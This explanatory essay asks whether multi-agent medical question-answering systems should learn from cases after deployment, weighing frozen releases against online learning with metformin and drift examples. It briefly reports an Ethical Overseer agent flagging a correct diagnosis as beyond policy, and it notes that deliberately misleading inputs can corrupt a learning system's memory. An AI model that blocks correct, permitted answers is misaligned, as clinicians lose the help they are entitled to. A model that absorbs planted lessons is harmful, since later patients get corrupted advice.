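# Should multi-agent AI systems that answer medical questions learn while in use?

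## How a multi-agent medical question-answering system works and what in it can change

A multi-agent medical question-answering system is a group of language models that work together to return one answer. Most are modeled on a hospital case conference: one component decides which specialties the question calls for, several others answer as those specialists would, and another reconciles their answers. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents from October 2023 to June 2025 and found this design in full in about 82% of the systems. Some newer systems also keep notes on the cases they handle and use them later, so the same question can get different answers in January and March even without a new release. Whether clinicians and patients should rely on such a system depends a good deal on which of its parts are changing.

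### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what text is likely to follow. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. It also depends on the prompt, which is the text the model receives when it is used. The prompt contains the user's question and usually some standing instructions that the user never sees, such as "Answer as a kidney specialist would."

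The prompt can supply knowledge that the model's weights lack. In retrieval, a search program searches a collection of documents, such as drug labels and clinical guidelines, and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt beside the question. About three-quarters of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed drew on outside knowledge in this or a similar way. The search program usually matches texts by meaning rather than by shared words. A second model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the search program picks the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

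An agent is a language model that runs as one part of a larger system, with a role, its own instructions and often tools or memory. The "nephrologist" and the "hepatologist" in such a system are often the same model with the same weights, and differ only in their prompts and in what each retrieves. Memory here means text or records stored outside the weights, which the system retrieves to guide later answers. This is a form of document retrieval in which the system itself wrote the documents.

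### One question, from arrival to memory

Metformin is a widely used tablet for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so it can accumulate in patients with failing kidneys and, rarely, cause lactic acidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of lactic acid. Doctors assess kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a laboratory usually calculates from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An eGFR of 90 or more is normal, and one below 15 means kidney failure. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), had manufacturers base the metformin label on eGFR; the earlier label used creatinine alone and excluded more patients. Under the new label, doctors should not give metformin to patients with an eGFR below 30, and the FDA recommends against starting it between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below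 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a 70-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 43, who has never taken metformin, can start it. *Adaptive Memory and Reflection Multi-Agent System for Medical Question Answering* (Murugesan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would handle the question roughly as follows. An agent called the Moderator rates the question's complexity as low, moderate or high. A simple recall question would go to a single general-practitioner agent, while a case with competing diagnoses or treatments would go through several rounds of drafting and critique before a senior "decision maker" chose an answer. The metformin question combines a drug, a laboratory value and some specialist judgement, so it would probably count as moderate. The Recruiter then picks the specialists, say a nephrologist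 and an endocrinologist.

Each specialist agent searches its own memory for the five most similar past cases. The nephrologist may well retrieve cases about drug doses in kidney disease, while the endocrinologist retrieves cases about choosing a diabetes drug. They answer separately, then revise their answers after reading the shared transcript, and a facilitator sums up where they agree and disagree. A Summarizer condenses all this into one explanation. An Ethical Overseer marks the result as approved or flagged, and a last agent turns it into the answer the user sees.

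The Overseer checks whether a response complies with a policy, so it can flag a correct answer. In one worked example from Murugesan and colleagues, the specialists correctly traced a man's jaundice to defective excretion of bile, but the Overseer flagged the response because naming a cause went beyond safe, educational explanation. It would presumably also flag a plain "do not start metformin". A safety check of this kind therefore cannot replace a check on accuracy.

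The last part is the memory, where each entry holds the question, the answer, notes, the agent's role and the time. While the system is learning, a program compares each answer with the correct one. When they differ, every agent on the team gets an extra entry with corrective feedback written for its role. Murugesan and colleagues switched off writing to the memory while they measured accuracy, to keep test questions from leaking into it, so their scores come from a system that had stopped learning.

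*EMR* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons from successes too, and sorts them into three levels. In the metformin example, the lowest level would hold the case itself, including the man's details, his eGFR and the answer. The middle level holds reusable patterns, perhaps "for metformin, compare the eGFR with 30 and 45". The top level holds general principles, such as checking kidney function before recommending any drug that the kidneys clear. The lessons are all ordinary text that a person can read, and storing them doesn't change the weights.

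### What can change after launch

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is what they call the scaffold: the prompt, the memory, the tools and the control logic that decides what runs when. Changing the weights is slow, but changes to the scaffold are fast and, in their account, reversible if someone has kept the earlier versions. A finer division is more useful for a clinic, because the parts of the scaffold differ a lot in how well anyone can check or undo a change. The times in the table are rough.

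| Part | How fast it can change | Who can inspect it | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the operator trains | Hours to weeks, with a new training run | Nobody can read a lesson off the numbers; the operator can only test the answers | Reload the old file; removing one lesson alone is very hard |
| Prompts | Minutes | Anyone with access to the text | Restore the old wording |
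| Stored cases | Seconds, after any question | Anyone with access, one entry at a time | Delete the entry |
| Stored rules | Seconds, when a model writes them | Anyone with access, though the reasons behind a rule may be missing | Restore the old rule, if a copy survives |
| Document collection | Hours to days after a publisher's revision | Anyone with access; many of the sources are public | Restore an earlier copy |
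| Routing | Minutes for a prompt, hours or more for a trained router | A prompt is readable; a trained router shows only its choices | Restore the old prompt or file |
| A vendor's model | On the vendor's timetable | The vendor | Go back to the old version, while the vendor still offers it |

A bad stored rule does more damage than a bad stored case, although the two look alike in the table. A wrong case about one man with an eGFR of 43 will mostly mislead the system about patients like him, while a wrong rule, such as that metformin needs no kidney test, can mislead it about anyone who might take the drug. Rules are also harder to restore. In Shi and colleagues' system, when a new lesson closely resembles existing library entries, a language model either discards it or merges it with them, and the merged text replaces the originals. Unless the operator has saved a copy of the library, deleting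 the merged rule does not bring the old ones back.

Routing adds no medical content of its own, but it determines which specialists contribute to an answer. In *MedRouter* (2026), a separately trained network gives each specialist model a score between 0 and 1 for each question and calls every specialist that scores at least 0.5. The specialists themselves never change, but retraining the network could still drop the kidney specialist from the metformin question, which might change the answer. *MedRoute* (2026) trains its router by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, and draws up the list of available specialists beforehand. A language model proposes three to seven specialists for each question in a dataset, and the most frequent proposals make the list. A specialty that rarely comes up in that dataset may therefore have no agent to call.

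The last two sources of change are partly outside the operator's control. Other people revise the documents that the system uses. KDIGO (2026), which publishes the international kidney guidelines, released a new draft of its guideline on diabetes and kidney disease for comment until 13 April 2026, including revisions to the chapter on drug treatment. A document collection that updates automatically will take in the final text without any decision by the clinic. One that does not will become outdated, and the system is unlikely to alert anyone. About 98% of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed had no means of detecting drift, the change over time in patients, practice or medical knowledge that makes a fixed system less accurate.

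Murugesan and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-4o through OpenAI's online service and computed the embeddings with another OpenAI model. A clinic with that arrangement holds neither model's weights. A new embedding model could change which five past cases each specialist retrieves, even if the memory stayed the same. Shi and colleagues tested their system on GPT-4o and on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model whose weights an operator can download and keep indefinitely.

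In a frozen system, which regulators call "locked", nothing that shapes the answers changes between releases. Fixed weights are not enough to make a system frozen, because the memory systems described above all keep their weights fixed but still change with every lesson they store.

### Exams, simulated patients and real questions

Researchers mostly score these systems on exam questions. MedQA contains about 12,700 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA contains about 194,000 from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question gives the relevant facts about the patient and a handful of options, one of which the answer key marks as correct. The score is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Such a test costs little to run, and researchers can repeat it exactly after every change to the system, but the questions supply facts that a doctor would have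 to gather.

In a simulated consultation, the doctor agent has to gather information that an exam question would supply. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) splits each case into three files. The first holds the history and symptoms, which a simulated patient uses to answer questions. The second holds test results, and the doctor agent sees a result only if it orders the test. A "manager" keeps the third, which holds the reference diagnosis and the marking scheme. The doctor agent starts from a brief complaint and has ten attempts to ask questions or order tests before it must commit to an answer. If it did not order a kidney test in a consultation about metformin, the omission would appear in the log, whereas an exam question would have included the eGFR.

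The manager's mark S gives half its weight to the diagnosis, 0.3 to the supporting evidence and 0.2 to the treatment plan. Zhang then subtracts the cost of getting there:

U = 0.6·S − 0.2·(T/10) − 0.1·(E/3) − 0.1·R

T is the total number of questions, test orders and failed attempts, E is the number of tests, and R is the share of tests that returned nothing. A flawless answer after five actions, two of them useful tests, scores 0.43, and the same answer after nine actions scores 0.35. After marking, the manager can also write short rules of the form "IF … THEN …" into a memory, and in later cases the doctor agent sees the three most relevant rules. Both the patient and the manager are language models, so the marks contain some error, though two physicians checked 50 of the converted cases and agreed that all 50 preserved the target diagnosis.

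Exams and simulations both depend on ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the system. The case of the man with an eGFR of 43 comes without one. Under the US label, his doctor should not normally start metformin. In Britain, *Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Karalliedde, McCafferty and colleagues, 2025) would allow the doctor to start it cautiously, at about half the usual dose and with a kidney test every three months. The guideline is inconsistent about patients with an eGFR below 30. Its text instructs doctors to omit the drug, while a table gives no firm recommendation and notes that some specialists may still use it. Guidance also changes over time. *Prescription trend and lactic acidosis in patients prescribed metformin before and after the revision of package insert*, a study by Japan's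 drug regulator, reports that the US and the EU began allowing metformin for patients with moderately reduced kidney function in 2016, and Japan did so in June 2019. During those three years, a similar man with an eGFR of 50 could start metformin under the American label but not under the Japanese one.

Even the eGFR of 43 is open to dispute, because the result depends on the formula. A standard 2009 formula, without its adjustment for Black patients, gives 43 for a 70-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 milligrams per decilitre. The 2021 version gives 46, which puts him above the American threshold for starting metformin. The FDA does not specify which formula to use. In *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility in Patients*, Traiwanatham, Jantarapootirat and colleagues (2026) applied five formulas to the records of 46,788 Thai patients with diabetes.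 Depending on the formula, between 0.6% and 3.7% of those taking metformin had an eGFR below 30 and should not have been taking it under the American rule.

An exam writer can remove these difficulties by stating the eGFR as a fact, making clear whose rules apply and offering only one defensible option. The learning systems described here rely on the exam writer having done this. Murugesan and colleagues' system writes a corrective entry only when an answer differs from the key, and Shi and colleagues' system uses the key to decide whether to store a case in its library as a success or a warning. In a clinic, someone or something else would have to judge the answer before the system could learn from the man with the eGFR of 43.

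## The arguments for learning in use and for staying frozen

Suppose a clinic has a kidney specialist judge the answer about the man with an eGFR of 43, and the specialist marks it wrong. The operator can store the correction at once, so the system can use it for the next similar patient, or hold it back until a new version of the whole system has passed its tests. Doctors, engineers and regulators have argued over this choice since at least 2019, when the FDA issued a draft framework for medical software that adapts after approval. Their disagreement is partly about terminology.

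### Three terms

A frozen system changes only through scheduled updates, which the operator prepares offline, tests as a whole and releases as numbered versions. A clinic could release a new version every month and still run a frozen system between releases. Online learning means changing the system during use, from the cases it handles, without a separate release for each change.

Other writers use different definitions. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) quotes the FDA's definition of a "locked" algorithm, which gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail the first half of that definition even when nothing in it has changed. AI researchers often call a system frozen when only its weights are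 fixed. The agents in *Memento-Skills* (2026) have fixed weights but keep a growing library of skills that they revise after each task, so they are online learners in the sense used here.

"Continual learning" is equally ambiguous. The FDA's glossary applies it to any model with a defined process for learning from new data, and adds that developers typically validate the changes, so the term could cover scheduled updates too. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* (Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues, 2022) uses "continuous learning" for software that changes in real time without controlled version releases. Someone who supports learning in the FDA's sense may therefore not disagree with someone who opposes it in the paper's sense.

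### How often a system changes, and what it learns from

People also tend to merge two separate questions. One is how often the system changes. The other is whether it learns from outside sources or from its own answers. Any combination is possible:

| | Learns from outside sources | Learns from its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rarely | A yearly release with the new guidelines | A quarterly release built from logged answers |
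| Changes often | A nightly import of revised drug labels | A new memory entry after every case |

Frequent change leaves little time for testing. A system that learns from its own answers also risks a feedback loop, in which learning from a wrong answer leads it to give more wrong answers. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, calls on makers of adaptive models to eliminate such loops or reduce them as far as possible. Updating the system less often does not do that by itself. If the logs contain answers that wrongly allow metformin at an eGFR of 25, a quarterly release trained on them will learn the same mistake. Testers may catch it if their questions cover it.

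Many lessons fall between the two columns. In Murugesan and colleagues' system, a lesson starts from the agents' own answer, which is then checked against an exam key. The source of the judgement is what matters. A specialist's correction or a later blood test counts as outside evidence, but approval by another agent doesn't, especially when both agents run on the same model.

### Four hard cases

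A model with fixed weights that searches the latest journals falls between staying frozen and learning online. The articles it finds shape its answers, but it learns nothing from the cases it handles. The operator can add new documents through scheduled updates. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* (2026) recommends adding them in stages, testing the system on reference cases, comparing it with the version before it and trying it on a small share of users first, with criteria for returning to the previous version. The drawback is that an urgent safety warning has to pass through the same steps, unless the operator keeps a faster route for it.

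A memory of one patient's history is harder to classify. If the system notes that the man once had lactic acidosis and retrieves the note at his next visit, only the answers about him change. The doctor could have typed the same fact into the question, so it makes sense to treat the note as part of the question rather than as a change to the system. That reasoning no longer applies once the system draws a rule from the note. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, classify a system that tunes itself to one patient's body as adaptive. By that standard, a system that learns a rule such as "ignore this man's high creatinine" is also adaptive, although the rule can harm only him.

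Suppose a program rewrites the agents' prompts every night, using the day's cases. If the new prompts go live without a test of the whole system, this is online learning in daily batches, not a scheduled update, even though the program runs on a schedule. The operator has a frozen system with very frequent releases if each night's version is numbered and has to pass the tests before it goes live.

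The last case is a vendor that replaces the model without telling anyone. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had commercial language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, the providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities was only about four-fifths as strong. Facchini uses "version drift" for a change in how a provider serves the same model, and "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check.

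A clinic that rents a model depends on the same kind of provider, though hiring and investment are very different from kidney disease. Its system is not frozen, and the clinic may have no way to tell. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model answering questions may not be the one described in the compliance documents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new model until it meets the customer's safety and performance standards. This works when the new model has a new name. If the provider changes the model but keeps the old name, the gates have nothing to block, and the clinic can only rerun its tests and hope to notice the change. An operator that needs a truly frozen system should probably hold the model's weights itself.

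### The case for learning in use

Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, make the fullest case for letting medical systems change while people use them. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which developers train a model, freeze it, deploy it and then monitor it. Under "dynamic deployment", the training before release is only the start. The hospital goes on collecting signals such as readmissions within 30 days, expert reviews of answers and the time doctors spend on each note. It uses them to retrain the model, rewrite its prompts automatically, add agents or guardrails, switch vendors or train the users. Put as numbered premises, with some steps that they leave implicit, the argument runs as follows:

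1. Language models can learn from new cases and corrections after release, through retraining or simply through text in their prompts.
2. What happens to patients depends on the whole system, including its users, its interface and its other agents, and that system keeps changing even when the weights do not.
3. Tests before release are a poor guide to performance in a clinic, so somebody has to measure the system in use anyway.
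4. Those measurements show which changes would help, and acting on them improves the answers more often than it damages them.
5. A well-designed trial can catch a harmful change before it affects many patients.
6. If a system has learned something that would help the next patient, withholding it needs a good reason.

Hence medical systems should keep learning in use, within trials that monitor them.

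Few people on either side would dispute that language models can learn after release. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, raised the success rates of two models with fixed weights by turning the outcome of each task into written rules that the agents could retrieve later. It is much less certain that feedback from a hospital will improve medical answers in the same way. Rosenthal and colleagues concede that patient outcomes, the most important signal, may also be the hardest to collect.

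Rosenthal and colleagues cite early drug testing as a precedent for a trial of a changing system. In some phase I trials, a statistical model estimates the safe dose from the patients treated so far and helps to choose the dose for the next one. They regard this as an early form of dynamic deployment. The comparison is limited because the drug stays the same and the dose comes from a short list, while a free-text memory can change in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

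A platform trial looks like a closer match. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers can add each new version of a model as another arm of a running trial and retire the old ones. But researchers need roughly 1,000 judged answers from each version to show with conventional statistics that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%, and a system that adds to its memory after every case never gives 1,000 answers from the same version. They could instead put the learning system in one arm and a control group in the other, as Rosenthal and colleagues also suggest. This would show whether learning helps on average over the course of the trial, but not whether the memory is sound on the day the trial ends.

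Rosenthal and colleagues expect dynamic deployment to help less with predictable tasks such as reading images. They also accept that the risks might outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses, such as surgical robotics, and in fully autonomous systems. A specialist who reads a system's advice on metformin before prescribing can catch at least some errors. The concern about autonomous systems would seem to apply when the same system answers a patient at home, because there may be no one to catch its errors.

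### The case for staying frozen between releases

Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, wrote from Google Health and DeepMind, so they were hardly hostile to medical AI. They preferred periodic updates of the whole system, each after a full evaluation of its clinical significance, to continuous updates that "may result in drift". By drift they seem to mean that the system wanders from its tested behaviour, rather than that medicine moves on. Here is the case for their preference in the same form, with premises from several authors:

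1. A system that learns in use can pick up a false or dangerous lesson, or lose something it used to get right.
2. Test results describe the version that somebody tested, so each untested change weakens the evidence that the system is safe.
3. In ordinary practice, a harmful change can affect many patients before anyone notices it.
4. Clinicians need to know how a system behaves in order to judge when to trust it, and they cannot keep up if it changes constantly.
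5. Scheduled updates can repair most of the damage from drift soon enough.
6. Patients should not bear the risk of an untested change when a tested one would serve them nearly as well.

Hence a medical system should stay frozen between tested releases.

Hatherley and Sparrow make much of the case for staying frozen, although they also see large benefits in adaptive systems. They describe a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real but misleading, because the hospital had treated those patients more intensively. Testers have a chance to find such a pattern in a frozen system before release, but a learning system can pick one up afterwards. A deliberately misleading input can also do more damage to a learning system, where it can spoil all the later answers instead of just one. New learning can also overwrite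 old learning. Hatherley and Sparrow are referring to trained weights, but a text memory can lose lessons too, as when Shi and colleagues' system merges similar entries and discards the originals.

Hatherley and Sparrow also worry about clinicians. Two hospitals may start with identical copies of a system, but if each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, the copies will eventually answer the same question differently. A doctor who works at both hospitals would have to learn how each copy behaves. Hatherley and Sparrow admit that doctors already cope with new tools and with differences between hospitals, so they object mainly to the speed of change.

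Carolan and colleagues report that at a public workshop in 2020, two professional bodies for American radiologists questioned whether the FDA could ensure the safety of continuously learning algorithms without an expert overseeing each use. The two bodies warned that a failing algorithm could screen many patients incorrectly before anyone recognised the failure.

More recent opinion is broadly similar. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, distinguish periodic offline retraining, targeted corrections based on clinicians' feedback, and unrestricted online learning. They want the first two, and think the third is unlikely to be appropriate for high-risk medical decisions without strict safeguards. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and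 NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026).

All of these authors want the system to be updated sometimes. Kelly and colleagues say that patient populations and clinical practice shift, and that models will probably need periodic retraining. Their position therefore depends on scheduled updates coming soon enough. A monthly release is soon enough for a guideline that changes every few years, but not when a drug is suddenly found to be dangerous. In that case, the operator could still rush out a tested release, or stop the system from answering questions about the drug in the meantime.

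### What the two sides disagree about

Only the last premise in each list is a value judgement. The others are factual claims, and many are compatible. It can be true both that tests before release miss important problems and that untested changes add new ones. The arguments conflict directly over how reliably feedback improves a medical system, how quickly someone notices when it does harm, and how much accuracy a frozen system loses while waiting for its next release.

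Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) that focusing on whether a system is locked or adaptive overlooks the central risks. The patients who use a system can change, and so can the relation between their symptoms and the right answer. A model can also be unstable, so that small differences in input produce large differences in output. Because locked systems can have all of these problems, Babic and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring how systems work in different and changing settings. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer, and that outdated training data can make them more harmful than adaptive ones.

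This seems right but incomplete. Monitoring would help either kind of system, but the operator still has to decide whether to test the specialist's correction before the system uses it, and how long the patients can wait.

### A simple model of how often to update

Engineers outside medicine have studied a version of this problem. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining a model against a "staleness cost", the expected loss from answering current questions with a model trained on old data. The staleness cost depends on what people ask. If the advice on a rare drug changes but nobody at the clinic asks about that drug, the change adds nothing to the staleness cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) uses forecasts of future performance and sets an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile.

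In medicine, the main drawback of an update may be the harm it does. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose that a system loses d percentage points of accuracy a month to drift, and that an update every T months restores them. Between updates the loss climbs from zero to dT, so it averages dT/2. Each update also has a chance p of introducing a fault that costs h points until somebody removes it L months later. The average harm per update is p × h × L, and spread over the T months between updates it comes to phL/T. Together:

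average loss = dT/2 + phL/T

Waiting longer increases the loss from drift and reduces the loss from faults. The total loss is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2phL/d).

Suppose drift lowers performance by half a point a month (d = 0.5), and one update in ten (p = 0.1) introduces a fault that lowers it by four points (h = 4) for one month (L = 1). The best interval between updates is then about 1.3 months. Faults may be more common if the system learns from answers that nobody has checked. With p = 0.4, the best interval is about 2.5 months, and even then the average loss is twice as high.

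| Time between updates | Average loss in points, p = 0.1 | Average loss in points, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 month | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.3 months | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 months | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Daily updates look very bad here under the model's assumption that each one is as likely to cause a four-point fault as a monthly release. A defender of online learning could reasonably object that storing one case is a far smaller change than a monthly release and should do far less harm. If h shrinks in proportion to T, T cancels out of the second term and the operator should update as often as possible.

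But some small changes do great damage, such as a single stored rule that metformin needs no kidney test. An operator who watches only the accuracy figures also needs about four times as many judged answers to detect a fall half as large, so L could grow faster than h shrinks. Frequent updating is easier to defend if someone can check each entry without waiting for the statistics.

The formula also assumes that somebody eventually finds and removes every fault. If nobody does, the faults accumulate. After t months the system has had t/T updates, which have lowered its accuracy by pht/T points on average. This loss keeps growing until there is no accuracy left to lose, and longer intervals only slow it. With p = 0.1 and h = 4, a system updated every 1.3 months loses nearly four points in the first year and the same again in the second. A system updated more often than every 0.8 months eventually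 does worse than one that is never updated, because it loses more to permanent faults than the half-point a month it would have lost to drift.

Even this is too optimistic for a system that learns from its own answers, because the model holds p constant. Errors already in the system's memory can make the next lesson more likely to be wrong.

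## How frozen systems go out of date

The case for learning in use depends largely on how much accuracy a frozen system loses to drift. The loss of half a point a month in the update-interval model was an invented figure. Almost none of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed could measure the actual loss, so the evidence comes mainly from guidelines, tests of single language models, and hospital software that predicts patient outcomes.

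### Three kinds of drift

Medical knowledge changes when a committee revises a guideline, a regulator withdraws a drug or a new trial reverses an old finding. Patients and local practice change too, as when a new virus arrives or a laboratory adopts a different eGFR formula. Users may also start to ask different questions, for instance when a clinic gives general practitioners access to a system built for kidney specialists.

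Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe drift in terms of a model's inputs and the correct outputs, which here are the questions and their right answers. A revised guideline changes the relation between them, so the same question now has a different right answer. New users change only the mix of questions, but the system can still lose accuracy because more of the questions may be of kinds it always answered poorly.

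An operator can spot a change in the questions people ask without knowing any of the right answers, for example by counting topics. To spot a change in how questions relate to their right answers, someone has to establish those answers, which in medicine may take months. Feng and colleagues suggest control charts, a tool from factory quality control. The operator plots a figure such as the error rate over time, works out how much it normally varies, and investigates when it leaves that range. A narrower range catches real drift sooner but produces more false alarms.

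### How long medical advice lasts

Staff at NICE, Britain's guideline agency, searched for new evidence every week for its "living" COVID-19 guidelines. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 of the recommendations in these guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew it, but the median for drug recommendations was 335 days. Some of the changes only edited wording or links, and COVID-19 was an unusually fast-moving subject. McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 60 months for ordinary NICE guidelines.

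A guideline can stay in force after some of its recommendations have gone out of date. In ordinary guidelines, about one recommendation in five is out of date after three years, or roughly half a percentage point a month. So the invented figure was not absurd, at least for a system whose users ask about every recommendation equally often. It may still be too high, because new evidence often changes how confident doctors should be in a recommendation without reversing it, so the old answer may remain acceptable.

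### Outdated knowledge in the weights

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

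Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, rather than falling sharply at the date when the training data end. They suspect that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because they have had longer to accumulate citations. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found some support for this in the public training text of a model called OLMo 2, where the titles of older medical reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. If the explanation is right, a new model is already partly out of date on the day of its release, and an operator cannot fix this just by switching to the newest model.

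Vladika and colleagues also collected 512 questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Eight models, all released by early 2025, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. Random guessing among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so although the models answered poorly, most were at most slightly biased toward the outdated verdicts.

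### Decay in hospitals

Prediction models are much simpler than language models, but their decay is better documented because hospitals soon learn what happened to each patient. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed six years of visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, 409,307 in total, in date order. A model used each child's triage record to estimate how likely the hospital was to admit them. The researchers trained one version only once and retrained others at intervals from a week to three years.

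The hospital admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. The unchanging model's estimate of that daily total was off by an average of 2.7 beds in 2019 and 10.6 by 2024. Its ranking of patients worsened less. The usual measure of ranking, the AUROC, fell from 0.85 to 0.80. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who needed a bed than to one who went home. The model still ranked children fairly well by how likely they were to stay, but its probabilities had become too low, so an operator who monitored only the ranking would have missed most of the decline. Much of the drift appeared from early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia, so the pace may not be typical.

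Other models have held up well. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) examined two in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. One predicted readmissions and stayed accurate for about four years, apart from a possible shift in the last year. The other flagged patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had such thoughts or made an attempt within 30 days. In February 2021 that number jumped to about 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it stayed at about 22. A system that answers medical questions could similarly perform worse if its users started asking different questions, even if the medicine and the model stayed the same.

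*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) also treats decay as a risk rather than a certainty. It cautions against reading too much into a finding that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not show how many of a hospital's own tools will decay.

### What fresh documents repair

Keeping the document collection current lets the system keep up with some changes in medical knowledge, if it finds the right text and uses it properly.

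*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use evidence from an updated guideline when they are given it. For each of 1,709 real revisions, 14 models received the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98% of the time and gave a clinically correct answer 92% of the time, but incorporated the revision in full only 78% of the time. The models with downloadable weights incorporated it in full between 51% and 68% of the time.

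Models' reliance on what they memorised seems to be the smaller part of the problem here, although Vladika and colleagues cite research in which models rejected retrieved text in favour of their training. Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model that incorporated 59% of the revisions in full. Outdated content survived in only about 6% of its answers. More often, the answer left out a condition, misstated how strong the new advice was or applied it to the wrong group of patients. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to about 4%, but barely changed the share of complete answers.

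A language model graded most of the answers, but two clinicians checked 300 of them. They judged 144 incomplete but only 61 of those clinically wrong, because an omission can be harmless.

Finding the right text is also difficult. When Vladika and colleagues added the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each question, five models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best still reached only 42 out of 100. Guan and colleagues gave stronger models more elaborate search tools. In their test, GPT-5 scored 80% on current recommendations without tools, 85% with one toolkit and 77% with another. In one failure they traced, the model found the right guideline but also fetched other documents that may have conflicted with it. A curated collection that holds only the current version of each guideline should reduce such conflicts, as long as someone keeps removing old versions.

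### One question, three systems

Suppose a doctor asks whether a five-year-old girl who has had three urinary infections should take antibiotics for several months to prevent another. Vladika and colleagues use this question as an example of one whose answer has changed. In 2011 a Cochrane review concluded that larger and better trials were needed to know whether the treatment works. The 2019 update concluded that long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat infections in children, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against the risk of resistant bacteria. Assume that the clinic's guideline follows these reviews, and that its laboratory has recently found that most local infections are resistant to the usual drug.

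A frozen system built in 2018 answers that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. It keeps giving that answer until the next release, no matter how often the clinic's specialist objects.

A system with up-to-date documents retrieves the new guideline and probably answers that antibiotics can help. Judging by the results of Zeng and colleagues, it may leave out that the benefit is small. It may also suggest the usual drug, since no journal publishes one clinic's laboratory results. The specialist crosses the drug out, but the system keeps no record of the correction and suggests the drug again a week later for another child.

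A learning system can store the correction and use it for the next child, but it may still lack the new guideline. Without newer documents, it starts from the same 2011 review as the frozen system, and its memory may be full of cases that its agents answered using that review. The agents that Murugesan and colleagues built retrieve the five most similar cases, so after one correction the next answer could draw on one corrected case and four outdated ones.

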